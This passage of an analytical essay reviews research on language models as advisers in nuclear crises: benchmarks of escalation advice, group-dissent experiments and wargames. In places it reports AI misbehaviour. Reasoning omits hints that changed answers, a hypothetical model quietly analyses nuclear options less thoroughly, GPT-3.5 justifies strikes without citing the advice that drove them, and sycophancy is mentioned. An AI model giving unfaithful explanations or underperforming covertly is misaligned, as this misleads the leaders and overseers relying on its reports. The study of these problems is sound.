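*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing advice. The researchers asked eight models to recommend what a named state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every version of the scenarios five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

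The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in under 2% of its answers.

That figure and Payne's 64% to 86% count different things. Payne counts a game if a model used nuclear weapons on any turn, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2% chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in about 28% of such games, so the number of turns explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the models, the situations that build up over a long game, and the difference between recommending an action and playing to win.

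The benchmark's most useful finding for a leader is that the models' answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42% of prompts and Gemini on 13%. DeepSeek may advise a leader to make a nuclear threat, then give a colleague who asks the same question a minute later different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

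Across models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because nuclear doctrines differ.

None of these figures measures the quality of the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against and no human experts answering the same scenarios, so they cannot say whether a panel of officials would have agreed with itself more than 43% of the time. The multiple-choice format also left out private signalling, consulting allies and asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The benchmark can show that a model's advice is unreliable, but not how much weight the advice deserves.

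### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a model has no track record, a leader may look to its stated reasons instead. These help most if they are faithful, meaning they name the factors that produced the answer. Researchers test this by changing one thing in a question. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention what they changed.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. This is a problem because readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer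 explanations more. Newer models may do better.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer, even though it has no bearing on which option is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options in 48 graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. With so few questions, some of that fall could be chance.

Jensen and colleagues asked for a short rationale with each recommendation. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This is a sensible reason, and it may have been the real one. Testing that would mean running the scenario without the policy and seeing whether the recommendation changed.

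A model could also do poor work without any sign of it in the answer. For example, training might make it reluctant to plan nuclear threats, so that it analyses that option less thoroughly than the others but writes it up just as fluently. The leader would see a weak option and could not tell whether the option or the analysis was at fault. An aide could test for this beforehand by giving the model two equally difficult planning tasks, only one involving a nuclear threat, and comparing the quality of the work.

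A language model's explanation of its assessment is output from the same process it is supposed to explain. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) avoided this problem because its scoring rule was written down, so nobody needed the computer to explain a grade.

An unfaithful explanation, one that misrepresents how the model reached its conclusion, can still be useful if the reader can check the argument itself. If the model's explanation cites three brigades leaving their garrisons, the reader can verify that with satellite images, whatever led the model to mention them. Faithfulness matters most for claims that nobody can check, such as what the adversary's leaders would see as weakness. A polished explanation of such a claim may be worth very little.

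### Why agreement confirms so little

When a leader asks the same model a question five times, or asks three different models, matching answers are good evidence only to the extent that the answers go wrong for different reasons.

Ding's study took 50 answers from a model to each question and measured how often they agreed. More consistent answers were somewhat more likely to be right. But GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the science questions on which at least 80% of its answers agreed. These errors came from a repeated misconception or a consistent bias toward an option's position. Some of the answer keys may also have been mistaken, in which case the true error rate would be lower.

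Different models share errors too. Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and on ten of them the two chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance. The overlap was smaller with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and could have been chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A government that buys the three best models may therefore get three similar assessments.

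Agreement among models is weaker evidence when the same false report can mislead them all. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions about an adversary. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. But suppose a planted report misleads all three on one question in five, much as recorded engine noise triggered the sensors in Laos, and each model independently errs on 12.5% of the other questions. Each model is still right 70% of the time, but a unanimous answer is now right only 73% of the time. With ten such models, the figure falls to 51%. Ten models seldom all avoid independent errors, but the planted report always makes them all wrong together, so perfect agreement becomes a reason for suspicion.

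A majority vote among models can miss the right answer even when one of them gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Combining models helps when they are good and differ from one another. In the spring tournament on Metaculus, the two best bots together did better than the best one alone. Performance held up until the team reached about ten bots, and adding more made the forecasts worse. By summer, the ten best bots tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

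By the same reasoning, a leader has a practical case for keeping the ambassador. If a second model is as accurate as the first and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the two cuts the typical error by about 11%. If the ambassador's errors are typically 50% larger than the model's but independent of them, combining the two estimates with optimal weights cuts the typical error by about 17%. The ambassador adds more than the second model, despite being less accurate, because the ambassador makes different mistakes. This advantage shrinks if the ambassador uses the model to draft the cable that is supposed to correct it.

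## Experiments on dissent in groups that use AI

The ambassador's errors are independent, but that helps a leader only if the other people in the room listen. Ministers and advisers usually deliberate together, and groups overlook what their own members know for reasons that have little to do with AI. Unlike a hamlet score, a language model can produce an objection whenever somebody asks for one, so AI might add dissent to a crisis meeting as well as suppress it.

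### Two views of AI in the war room

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, scholars of international politics, argued in a 2024 article that AI could help leaders in nuclear crises. They summarise the argument in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of recommendations to the United Nations. They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear and recognising that one's own actions may have caused the fear. They argue that AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts miss. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of the article, AI also offers an unemotional perspective.

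In the invented crisis, a frightened leader may see the departing launcher brigades as preparation for an attack. A model's output could include another explanation, that the government may be moving its launchers because the blockade has led it to expect an air strike.

Holmes and Wheeler support their case with thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war. Thought experiments can show that good advice was possible, but not that a model would have given it or that anyone would have listened. In Payne's simulated crises, the models were playing to win and never made a concession. Holmes and Wheeler also warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, which depends on trust between people who have met.

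Toni Erskine, a political theorist, led the research project that Holmes and Wheeler contributed to. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) are more worried. They argue that people increasingly see language models as human, and so take their output for reasoned and even ethical judgement. This would deepen automation bias, and leaders might use their own judgement less and eventually lose some of it. Promises to keep a human in the loop do not remove the danger, because AI could still be an input, "or even the input", to a human's decision about nuclear weapons.

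Erskine and Miller overstate one part of the argument when they say that language models always make things up and are right only by coincidence. That is hard to reconcile with the models' forecasting scores. The worry about deference doesn't depend on that claim, since leaders can defer too much to a system that is often right. Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their concern about decisions to go to war is still speculative. The experiments on groups test parts of both views, mostly with ordinary people and peaceful topics.

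### How groups lose what their members know

Suppose four ministers are deciding whether an attack is coming. They all know the same three facts that point to an attack, and each also knows one fact that the others don't, which points to a bluff. Each minister has more evidence for an attack, but together they have four facts pointing to a bluff and three pointing to an attack. If they discuss only what they all know, they will all agree that an attack is coming, the conclusion with less evidence.

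Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that different members hold. Groups often fail to find it. Facts that everyone knows come up more often in discussion than facts that one person knows, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they already favour. Some members say little, and a group may settle on an early favourite before it has weighed the alternatives. A junior official who privately disagrees may also go along with a senior one to avoid trouble.

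In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could help groups by running their discussions. They put 1,475 Americans into 281 groups of five, and each group had to choose a city to host a sporting event. One city scored 6 on all the facts combined and the next best scored 2, but the facts each person held made the second city look better. Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking everyone to share what they knew, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o had no information about the cities. It spoke every 90 seconds, drew out quiet members and kept track of the pros and cons.

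Groups with the model shared more information, mainly because their least active members took part more. Neither these groups nor those with a human facilitator made significantly better decisions.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, which asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model, 26 of the 46 where it addressed the whole group, and 26 of the 46 where it messaged each member privately.

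The groups' starting points may explain much of the difference. The information sheets on the candidates led the three members towards different choices, so each group began with some disagreement. In the city experiment, everyone began with the same wrong favourite. A council whose members have all concluded that an attack is coming is more like the groups in the city experiment, where the model's help did not change the outcome.

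Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with the model were much more likely to agree, and they sent almost 60% more messages expressing agreement. Part of the gain may come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one for the right candidate. That is an improvement in a hiring exercise, but a leader might learn more from a split vote. The experiment cannot show whether the objections helped, because the same model also wrote summaries and prompted people.

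### Machines that object

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested objections on their own in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They formed 120 groups, mostly of three, from 350 online participants. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate prediction program. In some groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, arguing against either the program's prediction or the majority's view in order to test it. It either raised three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout.

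Only one of the four versions, which argued against the program's prediction and joined in throughout, made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and only narrowly significant, so with four versions tested it could easily be due to chance. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect.

None of the versions significantly reduced groups' reliance on the program when it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the program's training data, and the program was right only three times in eight on the cases of this kind that the groups saw. The devil's advocate did not reliably help on these cases either. That is discouraging for nuclear crises, which will also differ from most of a model's training data. A current model would argue better than GPT-3.5, though.

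A more persuasive objection might still fail in a group with a clear hierarchy. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* addressed this problem, as did *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), a design proposal for an AI that presents a minority member's opinion as its own to protect that person from reprisals. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tried this approach with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups.

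Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions favoured a cautious choice, and one "junior", whose instructions favoured a bold one. The junior believed that the seniors would decide the junior's bonus. Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which GPT-4o raised an objection every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own.

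| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also relayed the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI raised its own objections, but when it relayed their views, they felt less safe than with no AI at all. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors whose views it relayed watched the group dismiss their arguments and could not defend them openly. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact figures mean little, but the interviews fit the ratings.

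About 80% of decisions in the experiment followed the seniors' preference, and the AI's objections left the outcomes largely unchanged. This shows that a junior can be happier with a discussion without having more influence on its result. Because the tasks had no right answer, the experiment can't establish whether the seniors should have given way.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The idea that objections need a sincere person behind them predates language models. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites the psychologists Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) for the criticism that assigned devil's advocates lack authenticity and may lose their colleagues' acceptance. Chiang and colleagues add that dissent is most powerful when the dissenters believe what they are saying, and that someone playing a role may argue less persuasively and creatively.

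There is also a difference in what the listener can learn from the objection. Suppose a group is wrong in 30% of its decisions. An advocate with orders to oppose every decision will object whether the group is right or wrong, so the objection leaves the chance of error at 30%. Now suppose a sincere colleague objects to 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. When this colleague objects, the chance that the group is wrong is

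(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%

The assigned advocate can still expose a mistake with a good argument, but the group learns nothing from the mere fact that somebody objected.

By this test, the AI in the experiments was an assigned advocate. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer genuine opposing views without risking anyone's standing, but their instructions specified which position it should oppose. A model that estimates a 67% chance of attack when the ministers expect a bluff comes closer to sincere dissent if it has not been given their views, because its disagreement then depends on the evidence and it could have agreed. If it has been given their views, sycophancy may turn a real disagreement into agreement.

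Sincere dissent can also damage a career. Kattenburg criticized the South Vietnamese government in 1963 and then spent a period in obscure posts. A colleague who takes that risk shows how strongly they believe the objection, but a model can't show this because it has no career to lose. That may be part of what a senior in Lee's experiment meant by saying that the AI's words carried less weight because it was not a person. However, a model will keep raising an objection that has ruined careers, at least until somebody changes its instructions.

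A government could instruct one model to attack the preferred plan and ask another for a neutral estimate, as long as the leader knows which is which. A leader who mistakes an assigned objection for a real disagreement will give it too much weight, and a leader used to ignoring assigned objections may ignore a real one too.

### Allies and unanimous machines

Even an unpersuasive objection may help a human dissenter to speak. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people answered an easy visual question after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), they went along with the error about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. A junior in Lee's experiment similarly described feeling less alone because the AI also disagreed.

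AIs that agree with one another can create the opposite pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people in Japan to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answers. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The table covers participants who saw three AIs.

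| Task | AIs' verdict | Kept a correct answer when most AIs were wrong | Switched to the correct answer when most AIs were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Two against one | 60% | 46% |
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 90% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 75% | 31% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 54% |
| Speed dating | Two against one | 65% | 37% |
| Speed dating | Unanimous | 32% | 59% |

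Unanimity among the AIs made people more likely to give up their own answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. This was often sensible, since the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. But if a planted report misled all the AIs, their agreement would be a poor sign of accuracy, and people would still be most willing to drop a correct judgement. Three AIs improved accuracy over one on two of the three tasks, though five did no better.

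Tsuchiya and Baba studied people deciding alone, so their results do not show what happens when ministers can look to one another for support. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but when five AIs split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy. Some participants said the disagreement confused them. A leader who asks for a range of AI opinions may be confused in the same way.

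An AI can probably apply more pressure when people regard it as one of their group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a version of Asch's experiment in which people conformed 58% of the time when the others belonged to their own group and 8% when they did not. The seniors who ignored the AI seem to have treated it as an outsider. If Erskine and Miller are right that people increasingly see AI as human, they will find it harder to dissent when an AI agrees with the group or to ignore its objections.

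*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews two robot versions of Asch's conformity experiment, only one of which found significant conformity. It also describes an experiment in which watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. If that happens with advisers, a leader who argues an AI into giving way in front of the council might also persuade the ministers, even if the AI was only being agreeable.

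### Reading the assessment first

An AI assessment sent to every minister before a meeting becomes information they all share. If groups talk mostly about shared information, the ministers will probably spend the meeting on the assessment, leaving less time for the ambassador's knowledge of the adversary's capital. This is an inference from the hidden-profile research, as none of these experiments compared groups that read an AI's judgement before forming their own with groups that read it afterwards.

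The closest evidence is an earlier experiment that Chiang and colleagues describe, in which groups relied too much on AI advice more often than individuals did. They suggest that some members start from the advice and others follow the group. In their own experiment and in Tsuchiya and Baba's, people recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's. A council that begins with the AI's assessment lacks that protection, so the AI could influence it more. Ministers could easily protect themselves by writing down their own estimates first, which would also show the leader how much each of them had changed their estimate.

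Reading the AI's view early may help because a model with access to every department's files could put the four ministers' private facts into one document. Córdova and colleagues recall that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, different American agencies held separate clues to the plot and no agency saw all of them. The facilitators in the experiments could not combine facts in this way because the researchers gave them none, so nobody has measured what may be the largest benefit. The ministries would have to let the model read their files, and its summaries would have to keep the awkward details.

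### When the machine supplies the objections

The experiments give some evidence against the worry that a leader who can get ten objections from a model in a minute may feel no need to call the ambassador. People kept contributing when a machine was also objecting. Groups with the interactive devil's advocate that challenged the program wrote about 200 words more than groups without one, and juniors in Lee's experiment sent about as many messages with the AI as without it.

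Participants who had argued with the AI devil's advocate rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without one, although their decisions were slightly more accurate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion unpleasant. Another possibility is that teammates seemed less impressive beside an AI that always had a reply. If so, they lost standing in the group, which is how an accurate AI could crowd out human dissent.

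These experiments could not show whether leaders who use AI consult fewer people, because the researchers chose the group members, whereas a real leader decides whom to invite. AI could also lead leaders to consult more people, since a model that raises the possibility of a bluff might prompt a leader to call someone who knows the adversary. Researchers could test this by letting participants in the role of leader choose how many human experts to consult, with and without an AI that raises objections.

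### From a group chat to a national security council

The participants were mostly strangers typing to one another for a few minutes. Most participants in Chiang's experiment were between 18 and 24, and those in Lee's averaged two and a half years of work experience. Members of a national security council have known one another for years, represent departments with their own interests, and can see intelligence that the others have not.

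Some of these differences make the results look too hopeful. If a small bonus was enough to make juniors feel unsafe, an official whose career depends on the leader has far more reason to keep quiet. Relaying an objection through an AI would offer little protection, because everyone would guess that it came from the official who had served in the adversary's capital. Crisis decisions also lack the clear right answer that let Córdova's groups settle on the best candidate once they had the facts.

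Government departments often disagree without any prompting from AI, as the CIA and the military command did over enemy strength in 1967. This rivalry can give a real council sincere dissent that a group of strangers in an experiment lacks. Voicing dissent may not be enough, however, since Israeli commanders dismissed the warnings they received before the attack of 7 October 2023.

The experiments also gave people time to argue. Córdova's groups had to talk for at least five minutes, and Lee's had 20 minutes per task. The one devil's advocate that improved accuracy also made discussions longer, and a leader responding to a warning of incoming missiles may not have that extra time.

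## Crisis games and the effect of speed

The first report from the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) was six weeks out of date when it appeared, whereas an AI crisis assessment can describe events that happened a minute ago. In a nuclear crisis, that speed could give leaders more time for debate, or it could entrench their first impressions. Researchers have looked for evidence in survey experiments and in crisis games, where people play officials in an invented emergency.

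### Time gained and first impressions

Suppose the leader in the invented standoff has 40 minutes to respond to the departure of the launcher brigades. If analysts take 30 minutes to write an assessment, the council has 10 minutes to discuss it. If a model writes one in a minute, the council has 39, enough time to phone the ambassador and have somebody check the satellite pictures. Fast analysis can also calm people down. James Johnson, a nuclear strategy scholar at the University of Aberdeen who mostly worries about AI in crises, cites reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India. That made people less likely to mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

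The council gains this time only if the deadline stays where it is. A government that expects its rival to use fast AI may feel it has to decide sooner too. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the danger depends largely on nuclear arsenals. A state has less reason to use AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely if it is confident its weapons would survive a first strike.

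A leader who gives equal weight to the AI's 67% and an ambassador's estimate of 10% should reach the same figure whichever came first. If the leader's figure is higher when the AI's comes first, the order alone caused the difference. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A model that answers in seconds will nearly always come first. None of the crisis studies tested for anchoring directly by showing people the same two pieces of advice in random order.

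### An experiment modelled on Petrov's decision

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao describes putting 113 people in a similar position.

The participants faced five separate crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis had 25 warning indicators, which might show "no abnormalities" or an abrupt near-silence in enemy communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. That allows about four seconds per indicator, with no time set aside for the estimate or the decision.

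Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had fixed its contents in advance. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In one group, the AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome each time. In another, the AI once gave an unreasonably high risk when the indicators looked safe. In the fifth crisis, the indicators again looked fairly safe, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

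| AI's record in the first four crises | Launched a strike in the fifth | Number of people this implies | Expected reliability of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 | – |
| Right four times | 31.4% | 11 of 35 | 0.83 |
| Right three times, wrong once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 | 0.67 |

The AI's assessment supposedly drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it gave them no new evidence. People whose AI had a flawless record still launched more than three times as often as people without one, and their own estimates of the risk rose too, but the effect disappeared if the AI had failed once before.

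The last column of the table uses a standard way of estimating reliability from a short record. It assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing the record one considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the expected chance of success next time is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Expected reliability is 5/6, or 0.83, after four successes out of four, and 4/6, or 0.67, after three out of four. It falls by a fifth, while the launch rate fell by more than two-thirds.

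So behaviour differed much more than the evidence did, but this doesn't prove that people misjudged the AI. The choice was whether or not to launch, so a small change in belief could reverse it. Participants tended to launch once they put the risk of attack above about 61%. Someone who began at 30% and moved 83% of the way to the AI's figure would reach 61%. Someone who moved 67% of the way would reach only 55% and would not launch.

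The kind of mistake also matters. The AI's one failure was a false alarm when the indicators looked safe, and participants faced the same situation in the fifth crisis. For those who had seen the failure, the AI's record on such alarms was zero out of one, and the formula gives 0.33. People with the flawless AI had apparently never seen it raise such an alarm, so they had no relevant record and the formula gives 0.5. Counted this way, the people who had seen the failure had good reason to be wary, while the others relied on four successes that were weak evidence about the fifth crisis.

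Tao suggests exposing future users of such systems to a serious failure during training. That worked in an experiment with only four practice rounds, but it might have less effect on officials who have relied on a system for years. After 100 successes in 100 attempts, the expected reliability is 0.99. With one failure among the hundred, it would still be 0.98, so a sensible official would hardly change their mind unless they noticed what kind of failure it was.

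Tao also gave the crises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and justified the strike by saying the warning indicators looked high-risk. Both models are long out of date, and ten runs per condition is a small sample. Still, the result is a reason not to pass one model's assessment to another. The second model could repeat the first one's error and give a new reason for it, and the leader would think that two sources agreed. Tao recommends running such systems separately.

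The experiment's biggest weakness is that no participants received the same advice from a person. They might have followed a human analyst with a perfect record just as readily, in which case the result would show deference to advisers in general rather than automation bias. The sample was also small. If three of the eleven people who launched with the flawless AI had held back, the difference from the group without AI could easily have been chance. About two-thirds of participants said they had no relevant expertise, and the experiment tested the effect in only one crisis.

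All participants had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure made people defer. It also cannot separate the effect of the 67% figure from that of the recommendation to strike. Tao thinks real leaders might defer less, because they would try harder and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They might also defer more, because they would be under greater stress and might face thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to read.

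### Experts who wanted to know how the AI worked

Speed had the opposite effect in a game at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe taking experts on technology and on the region through an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table before trusting it.

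The discussions suggested other reasons AI might slow a government down. AI systems produce new material that somebody has to check, and rivals can use AI to fabricate evidence. The players considered a false video in which Chinese security forces arrest Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish it was fake, while the public demanded a response.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that experts examine AI advice and amateurs obey it. Tao's participants worked alone, had less than two minutes and had seen the AI succeed. Carnegie's experts could talk to colleagues and had no track record for the AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh report no timings. The experts' AI assistant was also imaginary, so it could not answer their questions. A real language model would have answered within seconds, and in He and colleagues' experiment on loan applications, people who could question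 GPT-4 freely were the worst at resisting bad advice. With a real model, the experts might have finished their examination quickly and been overconfident in the result.

Chivvis and Kavanagh allow that experts might sometimes defer to the AI. If people thought it was nearly infallible, an analyst might hesitate to contradict it, especially when time was short. One participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there.

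They also point out that the ministry that builds the best system could gain influence over the others, and that the Department of Defense has the most money to build one. This could crowd out dissent even if nobody defers to a machine. In the invented crisis, the foreign ministry's ambassador might be arguing against an assessment that looks neutral but reflects the defence ministry's assumptions. The 1967 dispute over enemy strength had a similar imbalance, since the military command controlled the total that the CIA was disputing.

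### Experience with AI and the comparison with human advisers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compares AI advice with human advice, which Tao's experiment does not, although its task was much simpler. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's planes or the enemy's. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds. They answered, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

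The researchers also measured each person's background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that this middle group knows enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

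The figures count people who switched to a right answer together with people who switched to a wrong one. They show that experienced people relied on the AI less, but not that they relied on it more wisely.

People switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. Tao's participants had seen their AI succeed four times, which makes it more like the well-tested adviser, so a trusted human might have influenced them at least as much.

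Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same aircraft task in the earlier study. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For the trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for skill and other differences. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

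The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice. If they did, many of the people who "rejected" the advice had already given the same answer. The cadets also did the task in 2025 and the public in 2022, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect three years of practice with chatbots.

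Participants in the aircraft studies often kept their own answers, even with only a few seconds to decide. They had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Tao's participants read the AI's assessment before giving any estimate. This difference in order may partly explain the different results, which would support the suggestion that ministers write down their own view before they open an AI assessment. But the comparison is weak evidence, because identifying a plane from its wings is very different from judging a government's intentions.

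### Players who believed the AI when it agreed with them

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis that Pogrebna and Paul ran for the European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation. The players included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group played the same crisis three times. In the first round, the players had only intelligence updates, diplomatic options and one another. In the second, they also faced AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, an AI tool flagged where bias might affect their decisions.

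Groups of players tended to take the AI's output as confirmation when it fitted their expectations. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one player said. Groups were more likely to set aside output that did not fit than to ask why it differed. Players who were unsure of themselves were the exception, and could come to rely on the system too much. This fits the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which an AI's stated confidence affected undecided people most.

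If leaders behave this way, fast advice will mostly strengthen whatever they already suspect. A leader who fears an attack will accept the 67%, and one who expects a bluff will find a reason to dismiss it, which is more dangerous if the AI is right. Some players also worried that a low forecast probability of conflict might tempt a leader to take more risks.

Pogrebna and Paul come closest to describing the anchoring effect of speed. Several players noted that officials rarely have time to check every source, so first impressions often shape how they interpret what follows. Some groups imagined the AI becoming a "temporal anchor", with the timing and form of its warnings setting the rhythm of discussion regardless of what they predicted. But these are players' reflections on what leaders might do, and the report gives no counts or measurements. The players also went through the rounds in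 a fixed order, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the AI tool from that of practice.

Players in other games have been cautious about handing decisions to AI. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of playing a Chinese military leader in a game that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. The players had to decide how to use an AI system that could coordinate ships' defences and fire on threats, and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group insisted that a person give the final order, even as the crisis got worse.

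The players' caution may not carry over to an AI that only gives advice. They kept control of the weapons, but Tao's participants also made the launch decision themselves. Requiring a person to give the order does not protect against a false belief that person got from the AI. Hoover had run a similar game since 2023. *AI GONE AWRY Game*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, describes it as a test of how players would use a new AI tool during a crisis over Taiwan. In the 2025 version of the game, the system malfunctioned and killed American troops despite the players' precaution.

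### Johnson's "synthetic foresight"

Johnson argues that generative AI will blur the distinction strategists have kept between forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, and foresight, which explores what might happen, likely or not, so that a government is less surprised. A language model can attach a percentage to a vivid scenario, and a leader may mistake the imagined scenario for a prediction. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" and thinks it could destabilise a crisis in three ways.

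1. It could make improbable escalation seem normal. Analysts have often avoided predicting disasters, because most such predictions turn out wrong and damage the analyst's reputation. A model has no reputation to protect and can generate nuclear scenarios all day. Planners who keep seeing them may begin to treat them as ordinary possibilities and write them into their plans.
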